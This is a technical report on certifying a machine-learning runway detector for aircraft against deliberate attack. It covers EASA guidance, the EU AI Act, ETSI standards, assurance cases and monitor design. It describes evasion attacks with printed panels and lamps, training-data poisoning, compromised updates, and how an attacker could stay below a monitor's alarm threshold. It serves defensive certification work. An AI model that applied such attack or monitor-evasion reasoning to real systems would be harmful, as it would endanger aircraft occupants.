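6. Combine the severity of each attack with its difficulty, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, write the justification for certification, including how the risk will stay acceptable. If it isn't, add a mitigation and evaluate how well it works.
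7. Repeat step 6 until every remaining risk is acceptable.

The threat register already contains much of this, since its harm and feasibility ratings correspond to severity and difficulty. At the end, the product must have no "identifiable vulnerabilities", or none that an attacker could exploit with an unacceptable effect. A vulnerability that nobody has identified does not prevent approval.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the product. In EASA's example, the risk of an attack with a potential "major" effect, a middle grade on aviation's severity scale, may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter, so a detector with the same weakness could pass on only one of them.

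EASA accepts a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness testing, inspections and reviews as evidence that a mitigation works. It adds testing from the perspective of a potential adversary only "when necessary", and does not specify how much that adversary knows. The developer of the runway detector would find it hard to argue that such testing is unnecessary, because the threat register is based on the assumption that somebody will buy a unit and take it apart.

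The method covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with the aircraft's information systems, which doesn't describe a printed panel in a field well. An applicant who reads the phrase narrowly could leave the panel out of the security assessment, and safety engineers might also leave it out because it would be placed there deliberately. The developer should agree with EASA on whether the panel is in scope before the assessment begins.

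The duties continue once the product is in service. Operators report security occurrences to the designer, who should consider whether an attack caused any reported event. With the landing aid, for example, a pilot who goes around because an attacker's lamp dazzled the camera may well report it as glare. The designer should also assess threats that earlier assessments did not foresee, and tell operators and the authority when one is unacceptable. If researchers published a pattern that misleads runway detectors, the designer should assess it even if no aircraft had encountered it. The method goes no further than this in dealing with attackers who keep learning, and the process starts only after somebody has noticed the new attack.

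Applicants may use an alternative to AMC 20-42 if it meets the underlying requirements and EASA accepts it. The industry documents that AMC 20-42 relies on date from 2014 and 2018, before EASA had published any guidance on machine learning.

### EASA's security objectives for machine learning

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, adds guidance specific to AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. A landing aid that only gives the pilot guidance is probably Level 1. The paper's use cases include a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean.

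The paper has three objectives for information security:

- **IS-01:** identify the security risks that affect safety, for each AI-based system and its data sets, including threats that arise from the use of machine learning.
- **IS-02:** document an approach to mitigating those risks.
- **IS-03:** validate and verify that the security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

For IS-01, EASA suggests that applicants consider evasion, poisoning and probing. The objective includes data sets, so the developer has to examine the image supplier as well as the aircraft. EASA's suggested description of evasion covers only "small perturbations", which would exclude a clearly visible panel or a strong lamp. The objective is broader, so a developer who followed only the suggestion could miss these attacks, which need the least skill.

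For IS-02, EASA refers applicants to a list of controls in a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EASA notes that some of these controls match its own objectives for how developers train and verify a model. A developer can sometimes use the same evidence for a control and an objective. For example, a record of who drew each rectangle can be evidence of both label quality and defence against poisoning.

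For IS-03, EASA gives the example of verifying robustness against poisoning before the model enters service by using STRIP, which blends images to expose a trigger. A clean result would fit the wording of the objective, but it would be weak evidence that the runway detector is robust, because STRIP has known weaknesses. Since STRIP is only an example, the developer can propose stronger checks. For evasion, the paper refers to adversarial cases in the verification of the trained model.

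The paper is much more specific about accidental failures. Suppose the detector misplaces the rectangle on 1% of its training images, and analysis shows that the error rate on new images should be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. EASA describes how to use the resulting 1.5% as an estimate of the failure rate in operation, then work out how far later processing reduces it. It cautions that such error rates are averages. The paper has no corresponding calculation for attacks under IS-03, where the only criterion is "an acceptable level".

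When a design relies on independent items to improve reliability, EASA suggests checking that their errors are uncorrelated. This safety check would work just as well for security. The developer could extend it from natural images to attacks by testing whether the monitor also fails on the attacks that defeated the hardened detector.

EASA's paper describes extra safety measures for cases in which a developer cannot fully explain a model or fully verify how it learned, but these measures are not meant to make up for an incomplete security assessment. For example, a developer who had never assessed the borrowed weights could not justify the omission by citing the pilot as a backup.

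Two further objectives concern operation. Under SA-02, the applicant decides which data to record and protects their integrity. Under SA-03, the applicant sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold. For the runway detector, one metric could be the number of approaches per 10,000 in which the camera and satellite navigation disagree. These objectives do require numbers, but the applicant proposes them, and they are meant to detect a loss of safety margin from any cause.

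The paper is not binding, and EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It can still affect an approval, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will handle an issue in one project.

### Part-IS and the organisations behind the product

An intruder in the developer's network can do more damage than a person with a lamp, since one faulty update may reach the whole fleet. The EU's Part-IS rules address this risk by placing requirements on the organisations involved. According to EASA, Regulation 2022/1645 became applicable on 16 October 2025 and Regulation 2023/203 on 22 February 2026. Both are binding. JD Supra's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* says that organisations need an information security management system with defined roles and direct management accountability. It also mentions a further 18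 months to reach full compliance.

Of the threats in the register, these rules apply most directly to the compromised update. The developer could use its management system to show who holds the signing key, who can change the build system and how two people approve each release. An auditor would look at procedures, records and responsibilities, which do not show how the detector responds to an image. An organisation could therefore comply fully and still release a detector that a printed panel misleads. A company that only sells images may not be an approved aviation organisation, in which case the developer has to control that company's work through the contract.

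### EASA's proposals

EASA is turning the concept paper into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework, accepted methods and guidance for that framework, adaptations for the aviation domains named in the EU's AI Act, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. The regulations EASA intends to amend include Part-IS and those on initial airworthiness.

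EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft for public comment. EASA describes this one as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each domain. Until EASA adopts both, the general specifications do not determine whether a landing aid receives approval.

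Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on the main changes. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. A safety-related model would not be allowed to learn in operation, and developers would introduce each update through a controlled process. The proposal would also initially limit how critical an AI system may be. That limit could affect the landing aid more than any security clause would, because a system that can guide an aircraft off the runway is more critical than one that suggests a radio frequency. The developer might reduce the criticality by having the landing aid stop giving guidance at a greater height.

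The ban on learning in operation would stop an attacker from gradually teaching a detector on a flying aircraft, but the attacker could still stage scenes for the next round of retraining on the ground. When EASA told Halldale which challenges were behind the proposal, it named unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outcomes, changing performance and data from outside the intended domain, but not attackers. EASA does suggest that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage "cyber threats" and misuse after deployment.

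EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with a remote human or none. The runway detector uses none of the new techniques, but most of its defences depend on the pilot as a fallback, and a future version for an aircraft without a pilot would lose that.

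Industry standards are also unfinished. To complete its accepted methods, EASA expects to rely partly on a standard from a joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that this standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is broader than aviation law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. One paragraph deals with errors and faults. Another deals with attackers and requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality,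 and flaws in the model.

Preventing an attack that uses a printed panel beside a runway would include training and testing the detector with such panels. The comparison with satellite navigation would detect the attack, and the pilot would respond by going around. To resolve the problem, the airport would remove the panel and the developer would correct the model. Control might mean restricting the landing aid at that airport until the authority approved the correction. The Act does not define the five terms separately, so another developer could divide the measures differently.

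The evidence consists largely of technical documentation, which includes test procedures, metrics and security measures. The instructions for use must show buyers the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but the EU AI Act sets no minimum level. It directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of putting these provisions into practice and is written for the people who will write the standards and benchmarks.

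Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. This is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act. The phrase "take into account" leaves EASA some freedom, so the developer of the landing aid should watch EASA's rules more closely than the Act's deadlines.

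Those deadlines have also moved. *ARC-2* (2026) cites the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which also amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

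A European standard should eventually make Article 15 more concrete. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has drafted cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, *prEN 18282*, which arrange measures under the same five terms. On 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, CEN submitted the draft to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. Its listed publication date is 12 January 2027. The draft is not yet a harmonised standard, so following it does not give developers a legal presumption of compliance.

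The "objective criteria" promised in CEN's listing need not set a measurable level of resistance. For example, "the developer has tested the model with adversarial inputs" is objective because an assessor can check it, but meeting this criterion doesn't show how strong the inputs were or how often they succeeded.

In the meantime, national authorities refer developers to older standards. The *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, cites ISO/IEC 27001 on information security management and ISO/IEC 27017 on cloud security. Both would help the developer protect the training images and the signing key, but neither would help much against an attack that uses a lamp.

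### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, another European standards body, has written a security standard, EN 304 223, for AI models and systems in general. It has 13 principles in five lifecycle phases: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of life.

According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, at the design stage organisations assess risks early, document important architectural decisions and enable people to monitor the system and intervene. During development, they keep a record of assets, control access, secure components supplied by third parties and test robustness in a structured way. The maintenance principles cover security updates and monitoring the system's behaviour.

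The last principle covers the disposal of data and models. An operator who followed the standard would erase the runway detector's model before selling or scrapping the hardware. The threat register's assumption that some attacker knows the model completely would still hold, because working units remain on sale.

The standard is voluntary, and no aviation rule described here makes it a condition of approval. A companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity with it. Such an assessment could support the landing aid developer's claim to have followed good practice. It would not replace the aviation risk assessment, because a general standard cannot specify how far a rectangle may move before an aircraft is in danger.

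### Adaptive attackers and pass marks

The table compares the rules and standards that are already available, and leaves out the drafts because their terms may still change.

| Regime | Legal force | At design | Before release | In operation | Must testers use adaptive attacks? | Measurable pass mark for attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 20-42 | One accepted method; applicants may propose another | Assess security risks | Verify mitigations by analysis, tests, inspections and reviews | Report occurrences; assess new threats | Not explicitly; adversary's perspective "when necessary" | No; acceptability depends on the product |
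| EASA Issue 02 | Not binding, but usable in a project | Identify AI-specific threats; document mitigations | Verify that controls work | Record data; check design assumptions | No | No; "an acceptable level" |
| Part-IS | Binding on the organisations it covers | Manage the organisation's security risks | Same management system | Same management system | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from the new dates; indirect for aviation | Build in appropriate cybersecurity | Document tests and measures | Keep performance consistent; handle attacks | No | No; the provider states the level tested |
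| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Assess threats and plan for human intervention | Protect assets and suppliers; test security | Monitor, update and dispose securely | No | No |

The text does not state how strong the attacks must be, so two developers could follow it and produce very different evidence. One might test small pixel changes with a standard set of attacks and run STRIP on the training images. The other might give a complete unit to an independent team for three months and let it build panels and program lamps. Both could describe their work as security-oriented robustness testing. An authority could still reject the first developer's evidence as insufficient, but would have to rely on its own judgement.

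There are good reasons not to set a numerical limit on attack success rates. Attacks improve faster than authorities can amend rules, and the harm depends on the product. A success rate of 1% may be tolerable for an attack that only forces a go-around, but not for one that puts an aircraft beside the runway. Developers would also design their systems to pass the test. In the engine-maintenance experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector would have passed a limit of 0.5% on the fixed attack's success rate and the physics check would have failed, although the physics check resisted adaptive attacks far better.

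That example counts more against a pass mark based on fixed attacks than against pass marks in general. An authority could specify the attacker along with the score, using the conditions suggested earlier for a trial of adaptive attacks, such as a complete unit and a stated budget. If the pass mark were that fewer than 1% of attacked approaches end in an undetected position error beyond the limit, that trial's 300 approaches would take 15 days at 20 a day. A pass mark of 0.1%, at the same 95% confidence, would require about 3,000 approaches and 150 days, so an authority that wanted a stricter pass mark might have to accept simulation for part of the evidence.

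AMC 20-42 does not prevent the developer from proposing such a test now. EASA encourages authorities to hold early, non-binding technical exchanges with applicants, and to work out which evidence they can review themselves and which needs independent assessment. The developer could use these exchanges to agree with the authority on the attacker's knowledge, budget and access, and on the permitted error rate. Both sides should record these terms before testing begins, because a developer who set them after seeing the results could define an attacker weak enough for the detector to resist.

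## Building a certification argument that assumes an attacker

Once the developer and the authority have agreed on which attacker to assume and which test to run, the developer must still explain in an assurance case why the results mean that the landing aid is safe enough. Assurance cases are well established in safety engineering, and *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes growing interest in using them for security. According to *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), the automotive standard ISO 21434 explicitly requires cybersecurity arguments. The landing aid needs a case that covers both safety and security, because the attacker would be trying to cause an unsafe landing.

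### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the monitor warns the pilot within two seconds". Evidence is a record of something observed or calculated, such as a test report. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. Engineers usually draw the whole case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

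A defeater is a specific reason why one of these steps might fail. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small drone. The claim that its battery has enough charge to complete the flight holds "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". They searched 20 years of literature for published defeaters and found only six safety arguments from ten papers. An engineer can turn many of their accidental defeaters into hostile ones by asking who could cause the same thing on purpose. For example, a jammer could cause interference that stops the battery reading from reaching the ground station.

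In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way to build these cases and distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for instance because the testers tried only old attacks. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which a printed panel moves the rectangle off the runway without triggering an alarm.

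They also want every step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. In most existing cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. To make a step deductive, the developer usually has to add a side claim, which exposes where the argument is weak. For example, "the defences stop every attack in the register" implies "no attack succeeds" only if the register lists every attack, which nobody can show.

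Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is

K = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. K is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

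Suppose the claim is that no attack within a stated budget can defeat the monitor, and the evidence is that a team of testers found none. If the claim is true, they were certain to find none, so P(e | c) is 1. If the claim is false, testers who only replay published attacks might still find nothing, say with a probability of 90%, which gives a K of about 0.05. Testers who spend months with a complete unit might miss a real weakness only 20% of the time, which gives a K of about 0.67, although both teams could report that no attack succeeded. Nobody can measure the 90% or the 20%, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise engineers to judge such probabilities as low, medium or high.

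Their standard for accepting a case is "indefeasibility". The developer must have examined every doubt it knows of, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. This is hard to meet against an attacker, who looks for weaknesses the developer does not know about. The developer can at least record the possibility of a new attack as a known doubt and write down what will happen when someone finds one.

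### Templates for a component with a monitor

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems, under contract to the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One template, which fits the runway detector closely, describes a sensor that contains a trained model, guards that monitor the sensor, and a recovery action. The argument has a claim for each of the three, and a side claim that together they keep the product safe.

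There are three kinds of guard. For the landing aid, an environment guard could check whether conditions are within the limits of the operational design domain, a health guard could check the values inside the network, and a behaviour guard could compare the calculated position with satellite navigation. Bloomfield and colleagues use no machine learning in the guards in their example, because engineers need more confidence in a guard than in the sensor it monitors.

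Each template comes with a table of defeaters, which the team collected partly in workshops with outside experts. Several apply to the landing aid unchanged. The guards may take too long, the tests may not cover the whole permitted region, or overly strict guards may make the wider system unsafe. According to the templates, an attacker could also design inputs that push a confidence value out of its allowed range, forcing the system into degraded operation.

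The most important defeater here is a missing or unsuitable threat model. Bloomfield and colleagues list it as important but exclude it because their guidance doesn't cover "security-informed safety", in which engineers treat an attack as one more possible cause of each hazard and check every safety claim for ways somebody could make it false. For this they refer readers to PAS 11281, a specification on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles, which their own company, Adelard, developed. A developer who uses the templates gets a good structure for evidence about the monitor but has to write the part about attackers.

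### SMIRK, a published case with an anomaly monitor

Complete safety cases for machine learning are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a trained model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the image passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground.

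The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an anomaly. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model tested it on images not used in development.

| Measure on the independent test images | Requirement | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
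|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK met both requirements with the monitor, but would not have met the one on false detections without it. However, the monitor raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the increase came from one figure, a male construction worker, who did not appear in the training data. The model had recognised him correctly, but the monitor rejected those detections because he was too different from the training data. On the developers' own test images, which contained no construction workers, the monitor had added only 20 misses.

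Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK's safety case does not assume an attacker. The draft standard they followed excludes "antagonistic attacks", so they do not discuss security and give it low priority among the product's qualities. They tried to fool the model with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, none of which had been designed to deceive it.

Assuming an attacker would affect design choices as well as the list of tests. SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the monitor has rejected once stays rejected, and the system does not brake for it. The rule is reasonable in a simulation with one object at a time and no attacker. However, an attacker who could make a single image of a pedestrian look anomalous might prevent the system from braking for that person at all. The fallback is a driver, who may not know that the system has ignored somebody.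 Nobody has tried this attack in the published work, but nothing in the design suggests that it would fail.

### The argument for the runway detector

The developer of the landing aid wants to establish the top claim that attackers of the stated classes cannot make the landing aid cause an unsafe landing. Vassilev's proof does not rule out such a claim, because the detector has bounded inputs. But the claim is too vague to test, so the developer first makes it precise, a step called concretion in Assurance 2.0. One possible version is that, in more than 99% of attacked approaches, the landing aid either keeps its sideways position error within 10 metres or stops guiding the aircraft within two seconds of exceeding that limit. These numbers are illustrative, and the developer would have to agree on them with the authority.

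Five premises support the claim:

1. The threat model covers the stated attacker classes.
2. Hardening bounds the effect of attacks within a stated limit.
3. Beyond that limit, the monitor raises an alarm in time, and people who know its design have tested this.
4. The fallback is safe even when an attacker triggers it.
5. The evidence for all of this is still current.

If an attack stays within the hardening limit, the position error stays below 10 metres. If it goes beyond the limit, the monitor raises an alarm and the pilot takes over. The pilot also takes over if the attacker only wants to set off the alarm, which is safe.

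This step is deductive only if no dangerous attack falls between the hardening and the monitor. Suppose that satellite navigation is accurate to e metres and that the monitor raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than T metres. An attacker can then cause an error of up to T + e without an alarm, so T + e must not exceed 10. In normal flight, the camera's position may be wrong by c metres in one direction and the satellite position by e metres in the other. To avoid false alarms, T must therefore be at least c + e. Both conditions can hold only if

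c + 2e ≤ 10.

With a satellite error of 5 metres, as in the earlier example, no threshold works unless the camera is perfect. That example's 15-metre threshold would leave errors between 10 and 20 metres undetected, so the conclusion would not follow even if all five premises were true. If satellite navigation is accurate to 2 metres and the camera to 3, any threshold from 5 to 8 metres works.

The evidence for the threat model's coverage is the threat register, a record of how the engineers derived each row, and comments from reviewers outside the team who tried to add threats to the register. The strongest defeater is that an attacker of a stated class may have a route that nobody listed, as with the technician who turns the camera by one degree. More reviewers would make this less likely but would not rule it out. The developer can reply that the premise concerns classes of attacker, not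 every method they might use, and that the comparison with satellite navigation limits the sideways error whatever caused it. This reply holds only for attackers who cannot reach the satellite receiver. A technician who can turn the camera may also be able to change the receiver's settings, so the developer has to protect the receiver separately or state that the claim excludes maintenance staff.

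Among the evidence from hardening, a signature check on the installed file or a robustness certificate can support a bound, but accuracy measured under attack cannot. The strongest defeater is that certificates such as PatchCleanser's cover only some images, and an attacker can wait for one that isn't covered.

There is no good way to rebut this, so the developer should narrow the premise and count every image without a certificate as beyond the limit. The argument then relies heavily on the monitor. Testers also have to try small changes to the image as well as large panels and lamps, because nobody knows during an approach which images a certificate would have covered.

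The evidence that an alarm would come in time consists of a calculation and a trial. The calculation gives the largest sideways error that can go undetected by the comparison with satellite navigation, and the height an aircraft loses between the start of an attack and the end of its descent (21 metres in the earlier example). In the trial described earlier, 300 approaches were attacked and no attack succeeded.

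One objection is that an attacker may be more skilled than the testers. The developer can answer that the calculated margin does not depend on the attack, so a better-designed panel would not help the attacker, and that the trial is mainly meant to catch mistakes in the software and the assumptions. This answer depends on the assumption that nobody interferes with satellite navigation, so the testers should attack that assumption too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing this work through a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. One team would argue that an attacker can cause an unsafe landing, and the developer would have to refute each step of the argument or change the product.

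To support the claim that the fallback is safe, the developer can show that the landing aid never switches to another automatic source of guidance, and pilots can practise going around in a simulator with the alarm set to come at the worst possible height. The most serious defeater is an attacker who triggers the alarm repeatedly, until an aircraft runs short of fuel or a crew stops believing the warnings. The developer can reply that the landing aid stays off for the next approach to that runway and the pilot lands by eye, so the attacker cannot force a second go-around with the same lamp.

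That works because the operational design domain includes only daylight and clear weather. If the developer later extended the landing aid to fog, the detector might still perform well, but the pilot would have nothing to fall back on. A team that looked only at the detector's test results would miss that the fallback premise no longer held.

### Can the argument rely on attacks being rare?

The top claim covers what happens if somebody attacks, but not how often attacks will occur. Engineers disagree about whether it should include attack frequency, and the answer can decide whether the landing aid passes certification.

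Safety engineers normally multiply. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap is and how probable it is, and most safety targets have this form. For the landing aid,

P(unsafe landing) = P(attack) × P(unsafe landing | attack).

Suppose that one approach in a million is attacked and that 1% of attacked approaches end in an unsafe landing. That is one unsafe landing in 100 million approaches, or about one in 340 years for a fleet that flies 292,000 approaches a year. If the authority accepts one in 10 million, the landing aid passes, with a rate ten times lower than the limit.

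There are good reasons to assign a probability to an attack. Money spent on protection against lamps can't be spent on protection against birds or worn brakes, and the developer can compare these dangers only if all of them have a probability. A landing aid may also prevent accidents at small airports that have no other equipment, so an authority that refused approval because of an attack that never came could leave passengers worse off. Those who reject probabilities also seem to use them anyway. The threat register includes a person with a lamp but not an army with missiles, surely because somebody thought the army unlikely.

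The first reason to condition on an attack is that hardly anyone can defend a value for P(attack). If the fleet flew for a year without a known attack, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one approach in 97,000 is attacked. Supporting a figure of one in a million would take more than ten years of such flying, and would also require that crews notice every attack and that attackers keep behaving as they have. Gohar and colleagues list this kind of reasoning among their logical defeaters as "arguing from ignorance", and give the example of someone who considers a battery healthy because it has not yet had a fault.

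*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains a similar inference. The paper applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One step in the argument is that because no novel attack has caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, an attack with AI's help won't either. This step is weak because the assessment is meant to find out whether AI changes what attackers can do. The paper describes the argument as incomplete and leaves defeaters open.

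The attack rate also depends on the defence. If somebody publishes a pattern that works, more people will try it. Suppose that one approach in 100 at a certain airport is then attacked. If each attack still has a 1% chance of defeating the defence, the risk becomes one unsafe landing in 10,000 approaches, a thousand times the accepted rate, although nothing on the aircraft has changed. The 1% is also doubtful, because an attacker who has already found a working pattern on his own unit has a chance of success close to 100%. Even at the old attack rate, the risk is then one in a million per approach, ten times the accepted rate.

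Multiplying the assumed attack rate by the chance that an attack succeeds works worst when the rate is very low. If the developer assumes one attack in 100 million approaches, the landing aid meets the target of one in 10 million with no defence, because the result stays below the target even if every attack succeeds. Meeting the target this way therefore does not show that the landing aid is secure.

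If the developer instead assumes an attack, the relevant figure is the 1%, and the authority has to decide whether that is good enough for an approach under attack. The risk then looks much higher. Suppose a panel stands beside a runway for one day and 20 aircraft with the landing aid pass it, each with an independent 1% chance of an unsafe landing. The probability of at least one unsafe landing is about 18%. An authority might well ask for a tenth of that, and the developer would then need a longer trial or a better margin.

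It is useful to both sides to calculate the attack rate above which the multiplied argument fails. Dividing the accepted rate of one in 10 million by the 1% gives one attacked approach in 100,000, or about three a year for the whole fleet. One person with one panel at one airport would exceed this in an afternoon. The authority can then decide whether it believes that nobody will do this, which is easier to discuss than whether 10⁻⁶ is the right number.

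The certification argument should therefore assume an attack by the stated classes of attacker. The objection about armies and missiles is correct, but it shows only that likelihood should influence which classes are included. Excluding a class then requires a written decision, which a reviewer can dispute. Multiplying the risk by a small probability of attack is much harder to dispute, and it weakens the requirement for every attacker at once. EASA's AMC 20-42 comes close to this position when it combines the severity of an attack with its difficulty, because testers can at least estimate difficulty from the time and money they needed. Probabilities are still necessary for other decisions, such as how many false alarms pilots should tolerate.

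### When evidence stops being valid

The first four premises describe conditions on the day the developer finished its tests. The fifth is that those premises still hold. The evidence for it is a list that ties every test result to the exact versions of the model, the monitor and the threat register, and a record of what has changed since. Its strongest defeater is a change that nobody has noticed or thought relevant.

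| Event | Evidence that it ends | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a stronger attack | Trials in which weaker attacks failed; feasibility ratings in the register | Robustness certificates; the margin from satellite navigation |
| The developer retrains or compresses the model | Certificates and trials; the threshold of any monitor that uses the network's internal values | The design of the fallback; the margin, if the camera's normal error has not grown |
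| The developer moves the alarm threshold | The margin; the false-warning rate; the time to a warning | Certificates |
| Interference with satellite navigation becomes common | The margin, and every reply that relied on it | Certificates; the signature check |
| Maintenance staff fit a different camera | Trials; the accuracy of the calculated position | The signature check; certificates, but only for images that the old camera took |

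Ordinary safety engineering prepares people least for the appearance of a stronger attack. When one appears, an earlier trial loses most of its value, even though the aircraft, the model and the weather are the same as before. Certificates and calculated margins last longer because they do not depend on what attackers know. This is a further reason to prefer them when they are available, even if a trial gives a more impressive number.

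After a model update, the claim that the new model is almost the same is not enough to justify keeping the old results. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a comparable case, in which engineers want to rely on a check that worked well on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have changed "a little" since then. They conclude that, without more knowledge of what changed, the old evidence is as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so K is zero and the evidence does not support the claim.

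An attack panel that fooled the old detector may well fool the new one, so the testers should try it first. If they found no panel that fooled the old detector, that is only weak evidence that the new one is secure, because retraining may have introduced a new weakness. The developer should therefore keep every attack that ever worked and run it against each new version, but passing these tests does not replace a new trial.

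A shifted threshold is easier to overlook, because it may be one number in a settings file. With satellite navigation accurate to 2 metres, raising T from 8 to 12 metres would cut false alarms but increase the largest undetected error from 10 to 14 metres. The model would be unchanged, and its signature and certificates would all still be valid, but the top claim would be false. Conversely, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that for one type of environment guard, any change to the model requires a new threshold, which may be impractical for some applications.

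### Dynamic assurance cases

In a dynamic assurance case, the developer links the claims to data from operation, so that software can flag a claim when the data no longer support it. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a US defence research programme, DARPA's Assured Autonomy, which extends the idea of a safety monitor towards dynamic assurance. They describe monitors as a kind of certification at run time.

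The landing aid's case might contain the claim that no more than 0.1% of normal approaches produce a false warning. If the fleet reported 0.4% for a month, the software would mark the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, and the operator would know which restrictions to apply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the interfaces between components. Engineers would write down the conditions assumed for a component, such as sensor quality or weather, and the requirements its output should satisfy. They would keep these specifications under version control and revise them along with the model, the training data and the evidence from operation.

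Little of this exists as a complete working system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice in running systems. It describes release pipelines that can automatically block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or its origin cannot be verified. But the mechanisms it covers rarely connect signals from operation with the model's history, the people responsible and the evidence for compliance. Many of the studies present designs or prototypes, and fewer test them under realistic conditions.

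The methods for writing the case are not ready either. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) criticise the 2021 templates as static because people must fill them in and maintain them by hand. They argue that, without automation, Assurance 2.0 itself struggles to keep up with frequently changing software.

Even with automation, all the claims would remain marked as supported if the monitor missed an attack. The developer therefore also has to add pilots' reports, published research and its own testers' results, and a person has to decide which claims each item affects. Setting the trial's evidence to expire, say two years after the trial ended, would be a safeguard in case nobody is checking.

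An attacker could also target the software that updates the case. An attacker who could falsify the fleet's reports might keep a false claim in the case, or cause the operator to switch off the landing aid everywhere, without going near a runway. The reports need signatures, and the threat register needs rows for attacks on the case.

### Security updates and a fixed configuration

An authority approves a specific configuration, meaning the exact model, software, settings and hardware that the developer tested. This protects passengers from untested changes, but it also slows the repair of weaknesses that attackers already know about.

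Suppose that researchers publish a pattern that misleads the runway detector. The developer needs four weeks to collect images of it and retrain the model, then three weeks to repeat the certificates and the trial. The authority takes another six months to review the repair, so the fleet receives it after about 33 weeks. If somebody publishes a new pattern every six months, each one appears before the authority has approved the previous repair, and the fleet always flies with at least one publicly known weakness.

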